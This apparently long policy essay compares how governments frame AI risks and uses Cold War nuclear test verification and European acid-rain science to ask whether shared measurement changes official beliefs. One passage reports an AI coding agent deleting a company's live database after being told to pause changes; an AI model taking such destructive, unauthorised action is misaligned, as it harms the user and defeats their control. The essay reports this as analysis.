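# Why governments disagree about which AI risks are real, and how evidence could move them

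## The disagreement, and how official documents are compared

Governments publish laws, strategies and technical guidance that describe different risks from artificial intelligence (AI). China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes "preventing loss of control" among the principles of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), US President Donald Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that would enhance "our global AI dominance". The European Union (EU) built its 2024 AI Act around "fundamental rights". The African Union, a body of 55 states, subtitled its 2024 strategy "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". These phrases suggest different worries, respectively that operators will be unable to stop a machine, that a rival will catch up, that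 an algorithm will wrong a person, and that a continent will miss the benefits.

The disagreement matters because officials who do not believe in a danger will not fund tests for it or require companies to guard against it, and one country's rules do little about a model that people can download from another. Rival governments have settled some earlier disputes about technology by taking measurements together, and have failed to settle others. To judge whether joint measurement could settle disputes about AI, we first need to know what each government believes, and most of the public evidence for that is in official documents.

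### The dangers and the tests

A risk framing consists of the dangers officials name in a document, how serious and likely they say each is, and whom they hold responsible. Four kinds of danger recur in these documents.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which impostors used AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials. This case appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

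Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. In July 2025, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. This was a malfunction and not a loss of control, because people were still in charge and the coding platform was able to add safeguards afterwards.

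Ethical harms are harms to rights, fairness, privacy, dignity or social values that result from the ordinary use of AI. A standard example is discrimination by hiring software. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) attributes the demand for clearer law partly to controversy over such discrimination.

Exclusion and dependence is the danger of being left without AI or of relying on foreign suppliers for it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised exclusion at a Geneva meeting in July 2026, when he spoke of the billions of people AI has not reached, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, raised dependence. He said countries have a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging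 AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. There is no agreed test for this. The World Internet Conference experts go by capability and set no fixed threshold. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based only on their hacking ability. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

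An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a shared evaluation, two or more governments share the design, conduct or data so that each can check the result. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to test advanced models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US centre CAISI.

Official lists of risks do not match these headings or one another. The World Internet Conference experts compared several. The AI Act sorts applications by level of risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised its framework around four management tasks, and TC260 sorted risks by whether they arise inside the technology, in its use or in its wider effects. Anyone who wants to compare governments has to sort passages from their documents into categories that the documents themselves do not supply.

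### What a document is worth as evidence of belief

An official text records what somebody was willing to sign, which may differ from what they think. It is reasonable to give a text more weight the more a signatory gives up by adopting it and the harder it is to reverse.

Binding law ranks highest by that rule. The legislators who passed the AI Act accepted costs for European companies and cannot quickly undo them. But law is slow, and a statute preserves a compromise among many people as it stood when negotiations closed.

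An executive order can be issued and revoked more quickly than a statute. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Trump's own order binds federal agencies but not developers. Under its terms, it creates neither a mandatory licensing scheme nor rights enforceable in court. Its instructions to agencies are still good evidence of what the government believes, because officials have to spend time and money on them within 30 or 60 days. One instruction is to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, so some of what the US government knows, and presumably some of what it believes, will never appear in a public document.

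Strategies commit governments to relatively little, and ministries write them partly to attract investment, so a risk's absence from one is weak evidence that officials dismiss it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of African governments' documents, finds that nearly all of them stress development, while power concentration, technological dependency and frontier AI get little attention. Officials may think those dangers are small, or they may have had limited space and other topics to cover.

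Voluntary frameworks are mostly evidence of what specialists think. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the 2025 edition of China's framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers. But in an interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng compares the 2026 edition to a ruler, because regulators can measure companies against it even though it is not compulsory.

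Speeches commit a government to little, but they sometimes reveal a motive that lawyers removed from the official text. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, as PBS reported. The order he signed in June does not mention China.

Diplomatic texts deserve the least weight because their wording has to be acceptable to every party. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions privacy, fairness and catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. A refusal to sign is more informative, as when China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) excluded declarations from their comparison of the two countries in *Promising Topics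 for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

### Five reasons governments might disagree

Suppose a testing institute finds that a new model can break into a power company's network without help, and sends the result to a government that has so far played the danger down. The government's response depends on why it was sceptical.

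A government may have lacked the facts. If so, it should revise its view once its officials understand the test, and the views of governments that see the same results should converge. Access to facts does vary. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that countries of the Global South commonly lack the capacity for technical assessment and safety audits, according to the Xinhua report *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). But in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts' dispute over loss of control is about what future systems will be able to do, how they will be inclined to behave and where people will deploy them, and a test of today's model settles only some of those questions.

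A government may also accept the finding but care more about something else. If values are the cause, its priorities should stay the same whatever the tests show, and should also appear in how it treats other technologies. Values can also affect what testers look for. Siddiqui and colleagues report two examples. A benchmark by CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order framed the chemical danger in terms of how much more AI helps a weapon-maker than the internet does. Testers using these two approaches could examine the same model and report different problems.

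If governments' positions follow their interests, a country in the lead would resist whatever might threaten its lead, and a country behind would ask for access. Both would change their positions when the market shifts, whether or not anyone has measured anything new. Trump's remark about leading everybody fits this explanation, as does a defence of free choice among AI products by the ambassador of a country that supplies them.

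The institution that writes a document affects which risks it describes. An intelligence agency will see a security threat in the hypothetical break-in, a product-safety regulator will see a missing certificate, and a communications regulator will ask what the public might read. If this is the main cause of disagreement, two offices of the same government should draw different lessons from the same test, and each office's usual wording should persist after a change of leader.

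The last possibility is that a government distrusts whoever supplies the evidence. It would then reject a result from a rival's company or institute but accept the same result once its own engineers had reproduced it. TC260's drafters hint at this distrust when they complain that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. Distrust does not always stop a government from listening to a rival, however. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings about loss of control from researchers at the US company Anthropic drew attention in China. But policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks, which would have made the warnings easier to accept.

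These causes can combine, and a single observation often fits several of them. For example, African strategies might pass over frontier AI because governments lack testing capacity or because they put growth first. Distinguishing the causes is still useful, because a joint test can directly address only a lack of facts and distrust of the source. It can affect disagreements over values, interests and institutions only indirectly, such as by showing a government that a danger threatens something it already cares about.

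### A comparison, passage by passage

For their study, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 texts in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. Sixteen came from companies, and nearly all the rest from state or party bodies. Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts in the original.

Siddiqui and colleagues sorted what they found using an adapted version of the taxonomy from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which is Georgetown University's catalogue of AI laws and policies. A taxonomy here is a fixed list of labels, each with a written definition. AGORA's editors apply labels to whole documents. Their record for the first edition of China's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, has a one-sentence summary and a note that the text applies mainly to the private sector. Such a record helps readers find a document but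 has too little detail for comparing two, so Siddiqui and colleagues went line by line and labelled individual passages, using several labels when a passage covered several subjects. They also added a label, "dangerous capabilities", for abilities that could threaten national security on a large scale, including weapons development, hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication.

This produced 430 quotations. For each risk, two of the researchers independently graded the overlap between the countries, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a single grade. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" that the two sides overlapped but with important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

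The two rivals overlapped strongly on two of the eight major risks: poor reliability and limited transparency towards users. They overlapped moderately on five others: lack of robustness (failure under unusual conditions), bias and discrimination, lack of explainability, dangerous capabilities, and weak cybersecurity. The overlap was weak only on privacy.

That result is encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into it. Any buyer wants reliability and robustness from any machine. The label most relevant to catastrophe, "dangerous capabilities", covers both misuse and loss of control, and its single grade hides how much the evidence differs between them. The overlap was fairly close on chemical and biological weapons, although TC260 mentioned them in a 2024 safety standard and removed the mention from a later draft. On autonomy, self-replication and evasion of oversight, the researchers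 found some Chinese concern and a great deal more American discussion.

The mix of sources is a further problem. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, nearly half, but only 22 of the 189 American ones. The US executive branch supplied 161. To some extent, then, the study compares Chinese firms with the Biden administration. The authors acknowledge that Biden's order weighs heavily on the American side and that they finished before Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation withdrew the text behind much of the American position they measured.

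They also chose not to calculate an inter-coder statistic, which measures how often people working separately give a passage the same label, beyond what chance would produce. They relied instead on an editor's spot checks and group discussion. The statistic matters because coders can reasonably label some passages differently. Trump's June 2026 order, for example, opens by saying that "Advanced AI capabilities make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations", which require coordinated action across agencies. A coder using this taxonomy would probably choose "dangerous capabilities", which is defined by threats to national security. But the passage doesn't specify the danger or mention its likelihood, its seriousness has to be guessed from the call for coordination, and it gives only officials anything to do. A second coder could reasonably decide that it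 doesn't describe a risk at all, because it mentions "considerations" rather than threats. Later in the order, Trump tells prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Coders would agree that this is misuse and that the user is responsible. Without the statistic, a reader cannot tell how many of the 430 quotations are as doubtful as the sentence about considerations.

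### One word, several meanings

There is a deeper objection to all such comparisons. Two governments may both write "safety" and mean different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested this on EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They slid a window fifteen words long along each text and counted which words appeared in it together. They then scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

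NPMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ] ÷ ( −log p(a, b) )

Here p(a) is the share of windows containing word a, and p(a, b) is the share containing both words. A score of 1 means that the words always appear together, and 0 means that they appear together only as often as expected by chance. The word that scored highest with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, at 0.52, and "robustness" in the US texts, at 0.38. In the Chinese texts, the word that scored highest with *anquan*, the usual translation of "safety", was "stability", at 0.24.

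Guo and Zhang conclude that the three are regulating different things under the same name: a product to certify, a system to optimise, and an infrastructure to keep stable. They call this structural incommensurability and argue that cooperation fails more because the three are not regulating the same thing than because of rivalry or conflicting values.

The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the US texts, 14 of them with "safety", and if the window moves one word at a time, a single appearance of the word would produce that count. The European figure is much more reliable, with 715 shared windows. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so its neighbours come from two subjects that English separates. Al-Maamari similarly warns that Chinese policy documents can lose legal and cultural nuance in translation.

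A milder version of the objection still holds, within countries as well as between them. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates in 33 parliaments, found that speeches touching on AI rose from 1.06 percent of substantive speech in 2023 to 1.70 percent in 2026. Party families differed more in the political meaning they gave to AI and work than in whether they discussed it. Technical terms also vary in meaning. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term to include effects on the labour market.

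Readers can avoid this problem by comparing the dangers that documents describe (who does what, to whom, and by what means) and treating a shared word as a reason to look closer. Some differences between governments then turn out to be smaller than they seemed. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, found that NIST and Chinese regulators meant much the same thing by transparency. Whether a given model can break into a given server also does not depend on how a ministry defines safety.

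### When evidence has moved a government

Outsiders can see several signs that a government has changed its mind. It can revise its official documents to name a danger they used to leave out, or to call a danger more serious. It can change its institutions and spending, for instance by founding a testing body. Or it can impose binding duties on companies or on itself. These steps run roughly from easiest to hardest, and the easier ones can make a government look better prepared than it is. The World Internet Conference experts assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, so a government may open a new office well before its staff can run a test.

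None of these signs is enough by itself. To conclude that evidence moved a government, we need to show that the change came after the evidence and that nothing else explains it better. The revocation of Biden's order was a large change of text, but an election explains it completely. Lewis Brisbois attributed Trump's June 2026 order to the emergence of more capable frontier models. The timing fits, but there are other possible explanations, such as pressure from industry or fear of a rival. The case is stronger if officials cite the measurement, if the new duty addresses the measured danger, and if governments that never saw the result didn't change their positions.

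The test can also miss things, because a government may act on a classified result without publishing anything, or may have already believed in the danger and had no need to change its position. But if officials saw the evidence, had the power to act, and left their official texts, budgets and laws unchanged, the evidence failed to move them, even if they spoke warmly about it.

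## 1954 to 1990: nuclear tests and the measurements rivals made together

From the mid-1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether to stop testing nuclear weapons. They disagreed about how much harm radioactive fallout did and about whether a country could test in secret. Scientists from both blocs worked on these questions together, eventually at each other's test sites, so the record shows fairly well how far joint measurement changed official beliefs.

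### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

In 1954 the United States exploded Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, in the Pacific. Its yield (the energy it released) was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. American scientists disagreed about the wider danger. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if testing in the atmosphere continued, while Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted weapons development, thought cigarettes would shorten lives far more. A 1955 report by the Atomic Energy Commission did not settle the disagreement, because many critics saw it as a biased defence of the government's tests.

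The United Nations offered a less partisan forum. Its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), with members from 15 countries including both superpowers, first met in March 1956, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The members agreed that fallout was harmful but not on what governments should do about it. The committee's 1958 report concluded that steps to reduce people's exposure, including an end to contamination from nuclear explosions, "will act to the benefit of human health". But the committee voted ten to three, with two abstentions, against a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate halt to tests, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

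The IAEA probably gives UNSCEAR too much credit when it says the committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 laid the scientific grounds for the treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Richards and Zavales, who follow the negotiations closely, do not mention the committee. Both superpowers also resumed testing after its first report, and more tests took place in 1962 than in any other year.

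There is a stronger case that public health evidence in general influenced the test ban treaty. In spring 1962, measurements showed a significant worldwide rise in radioactivity from fallout, and several scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. That August, the US ambassador, Arthur Dean, presented a draft ban on atmospheric tests partly as a way to stop radioactive pollution. The final treaty also prohibited any other explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, so it addressed the danger that had been measured.

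But the ban also required less sacrifice than it once would have. The United States had learned to test underground, and its military planners had less use for the very large warheads that required atmospheric tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders more willing to compromise. France had a seat on UNSCEAR and access to the same findings, but it refused to sign because it still wanted atmospheric tests for its new arsenal. The health evidence helps to explain which tests the three governments banned, but their willingness to ban them also depended on their military and political interests.

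### How to tell a bomb from an earthquake

The treaty left underground tests legal, mainly because negotiators could not agree on how to detect them. A deep explosion releases no debris into the air, so distant observers must rely on seismic waves. The fastest of these, P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. By comparing arrival times at several stations, seismologists can estimate where the waves began. That location lets them rule out most seismic events as nuclear tests, because nobody can easily set off a bomb 30 kilometres down or far out at sea.

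For the remaining events, the experts of 1958 looked at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should rise first at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground rises first at some stations and falls first at others. The method proved unreliable because background vibration often hides the first movement.

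Seismologists found a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes in the early 1960s, too late for the negotiators. Shallow earthquakes produce strong, slow waves along the Earth's surface, and explosions produce much weaker ones. In a comparison of Nevada explosions and earthquakes with equally strong P-waves, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times larger.

### The Geneva agreement of 1958

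In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study how to police a test ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that a ban was a political matter, but then agreed. American officials wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible, while Soviet officials saw the talks as a formality on the way to one.

At the Conference of Experts, held in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Even that test had caused a dispute in Washington. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced that instruments detected it no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure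 to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested.

Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations, or control posts. Two American physicists calculated that a network able to identify 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would need about 650. The delegates agreed on a plan based on a British compromise, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships. They expected it to identify at least 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would still leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year that inspectors might have to visit. The delegates did not settle who would order a visit. Western governments wanted one after every suspicious event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

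*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's inside account for readers in US intelligence, describes both sides changing their minds. Soviet scientists had estimated from theory how far away instruments could detect sound waves from a blast. Three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and found much shorter distances, and the Soviet delegation accepted their conclusions with minor changes. The delegation also concluded from the Rainier data that earthquakes were harder to rule out than it had thought.

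Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted to stop Western tests while secretly continuing its own. By the end, every Western representative who discussed the subject with Scoville had abandoned that view. One reason was that the Soviet side had pressed for a more sensitive network than the West did, which a government planning to cheat would have had little reason to do.

On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year. That timing is hard to explain without the experts' agreement, though Washington had already been under pressure since March, when Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests.

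### How the agreement came apart

In October 1958, before the negotiations began, the United States ran the Hardtack II test series in Nevada. Only two of the underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave data good enough to check the Geneva plan. American seismologists concluded from these two that they had overestimated how strongly a bomb of a given yield shakes the ground. A 5-kiloton test would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones.

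On 5 January 1959 the chief US negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the agreed network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, whereas the conference had estimated 20 to 100.

Albert Latter of RAND, an American research organisation, then calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, or "big hole". An explosion crushes and permanently deforms rock packed around the bomb. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is so low that the rock springs back, and the waves travelling outwards are much weaker. Latter thought this could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel considered a tenfold reduction in apparent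 yield more likely.

American officials treated both findings as corrections that any honest negotiator would have to accept, while Soviet officials saw them as a retreat from a signed conclusion. The Soviets at first refused to consider the Hardtack data, saying the instruments were not those specified at Geneva, and asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the cavity theory to them later in 1959, recalled that they "seemed stunned". They conceded that the theory was valid in principle but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

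They also had a good technical objection. The Earth's structure weakens the waves in a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, and including readings from that zone made the Nevada explosions seem smaller than they were. The two sides could not agree on whether to exclude those readings, and the working group ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements.

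The Soviet side turned out to be nearer the truth about earthquakes. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would pass for five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was approximately zero. In 1959 neither delegation had the data to show this, and each preferred the interpretation that suited its government.

In 1960, Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. Soviet officials reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear test would under Rainier's conditions. Latter rejected the claim because the Soviets "have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales judge that the claim was about right. If the Americans had had their own seismometers nearby, they could have learned then that explosions in Central Asia produce stronger signals than explosions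 of the same size in Nevada.

The United States revised its position when its own research changed. By 1962 its seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and American negotiators reduced their demand from as many as 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev, who feared that inspectors would spy, offered two or three. The two sides could not agree on a number, so in 1963 they settled for the partial ban. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

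### False charges of cheating

The two superpowers agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both observed the treaty from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve it. The main dispute was now over how to measure the size of an explosion.

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, and the conversion depends on the rock. Richards and Zavales give these two relations for P-wave magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons:

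Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the energy in seismic waves than the rock under Semipalatinsk does. By the formulas relating magnitude to yield at each site, a lawful 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.1, and an analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at roughly 470 kilotons.

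American analysts knew they had to correct their estimates of Soviet test yields for geology. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) report in *The Politics of Verification* that in 1977 an air force review panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it was anxious not to underestimate Soviet tests. The Reagan administration later repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, called these claims of cheating incorrect and traced them to a failure to allow for geology.

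The governments could have settled the question by exchanging the known yields of a few past tests, but the treaty provided for this only after ratification. Senators who doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests held up ratification, which kept American scientists from getting the data that would have resolved that doubt. The governments did not exchange the yields until June 1988.

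### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists worked around the delay. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, and his officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions, the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site.

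American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July. By late summer they were running surface instruments at three places and planned to put more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep. The borehole instruments would detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

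On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest American tests. NRDC credited the vote to moderate members who saw the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. These members were impressed that Moscow had let Americans in at all. Measurements of nuclear explosions cannot have persuaded them, because the Soviet Union conducted no nuclear tests between August 1985 and February 1987.

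Soviet leaders understood the project's publicity value. The Communist Party's decision on the project, held by the National Security Archive, included orders for a *Pravda* interview and television coverage from a seismic station. In Washington, negotiators removed the House measure from the final bill, and the administration did not change its position. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites only if they also watched a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring system it preferred.

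### Each side measures the other's bomb

CORRTEX uses an electrical cable that engineers lower into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments record how fast this happens. Analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. Van der Vink and Paine report that, for a test near the treaty limit, a one-metre error in the distance between cable and bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

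In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods at each other's sites. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said this Joint Verification Experiment was meant to give Moscow "the information it needs to accept" CORRTEX. Soviet scientists attended an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists attended one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

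The Nevada result embarrassed the hosts. CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument American officials had dismissed as unreliable, had shown 140 kilotons, as planned. The CORRTEX readings were within its stated 30 percent margin of error, and the State Department insisted that the test was lawful. Soviet officials could have made the same defence of tests that Washington had called likely violations.

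*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimates the yield of the explosion in Kazakhstan at 118 kilotons, using recordings from four seismic stations within about 750 kilometres. The US government refused to publish the official measurements from that test, so outside scientists could not use them to check the government's earlier accusations.

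Official positions shifted afterwards. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency still spoke of a "likely violation". In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration dropped that wording and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. New rules for the treaty allowed seismic monitoring and CORRTEX-style measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 in September, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and ratification followed on 11 December 1990.

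### Data or political will

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says data from the joint experiment were key to the treaty's entry into force. Van der Vink and Paine think the argument over measurement was mostly a diversion. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep developing weapons and exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban.

They have good evidence. In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The next year, the administration complained of "inadequate data" on the accuracy of seismic methods. CORRTEX was also useless for policing a complete ban, because engineers have to know in advance where the explosion will be. Paine was not neutral, since he had worked on the House measure as a congressional aide before joining NRDC. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official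 who opposed a test ban, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues" because it could not police a complete ban.

Soviet motives were political too. A foreign ministry official told Paine that negotiators had gone along with the American approach partly "not to offend" Washington while other arms agreements were at stake. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Such contact may reduce distrust, but it does not show that the measurements changed anyone's mind.

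Political will is a weaker explanation for the years 1958 to 1963. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev all apparently favoured a complete ban, and the American position moved with the technical estimates, first towards an agreement, then away from it, then partly back. A mistaken belief about earthquakes hurt the chances of a ban by strengthening its opponents in Congress and raising the number of inspections that Washington demanded. A joint network might have corrected the mistake while leaders still wanted a treaty.

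By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments did not complete a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union ratified in 1990, which limited tests to 150 kilotons, required them to give up little by comparison. Both had already observed the limit for 14 years, and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for large warheads. The Bush administration told the Senate that it would not consider further limits until the treaty had been in operation for an unspecified period.

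Congress passed a law in 1992 that forced a halt to American nuclear testing. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, trace that law to the House vote of 1986. All three took part in the scientific exchanges, and they acknowledge that it took six years to find enough support in the Senate. The Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime, which probably did more than the seismometers to change senators' minds.

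## 1972 to 1994: acid rain and the ozone layer

People who argue that shared science can change governments usually cite the European agreements on acid rain and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In both cases, scientists from many countries pooled their measurements, governments accepted limits, and pollution fell. But West Germany changed sides over evidence that later looked weak, Britain changed course before its joint research programme had reported, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had agreed on what was destroying ozone over Antarctica.

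### The Scandinavian complaint

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén accused Europe's nations of waging chemical warfare on one another. Records from sampling networks showed that rain, lakes and rivers had become markedly more acidic over the previous decade. Odén blamed sulphur dioxide, a gas that power stations and factories release when they burn coal and oil. It turns into sulphuric acid in the air.

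Sweden raised acid rain at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich Western countries. Most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019). The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, persuaded them only by reminding them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

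Sweden took its complaint to the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972. Its scientists predicted that half the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years if emission trends continued. Meanwhile, eleven countries joined an OECD project to measure how far sulphur travelled. They reported in 1977 that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country.

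### How to divide the blame

Scientists can use a monitoring station to measure how much sulphur falls on a field, but they cannot easily distinguish British sulphur from Polish this way. They therefore combine the measurements with a model. They list emissions by location, use weather records to calculate where the wind carries them, and estimate how much comes down along the way. They put the results in a source-receptor table, which the OECD researchers called a "blame matrix".

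This example uses invented numbers, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year. Country A is large, and country B is small and downwind of it.

| Emitted by | Falls on A | Falls on B | Falls elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 50 | 550 | 1,000 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
| Total deposit | 405 | 95 | | |

Reading down B's column, A supplies 50 of the 95 units, or 53 percent. B could shut every chimney it has and still receive those 50 units. If A cut its emissions by 30 percent, B's deposit would fall by 15 units, to 80. In general, the deposit on country *i* is

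D(i) = a(i,1) × E(1) + a(i,2) × E(2) + …

where E(1) is what country 1 emits and a(i,1) is the fraction of it that lands on country *i*. For A's effect on B, the fraction is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 0.05.

Governments can check the totals in the bottom row against measurements from the stations. The split between A and B depends on the model, so a government that dislikes its share can still dispute it.

The shares can also mislead, because a country's share can rise even when the amount it contributes does not. British officials estimated that Britain supplied 12 to 13 percent of the sulphur falling on Norway in the mid-1980s, about as much as Norway itself. They expected the share to reach 20 percent by 1990, mainly because other countries were cutting their emissions. If Britain's contribution stayed at 12.5 units while the total fell from 100 to 62.5, for example, its share would rise from 12.5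 to 20 percent.

### A convention without limits

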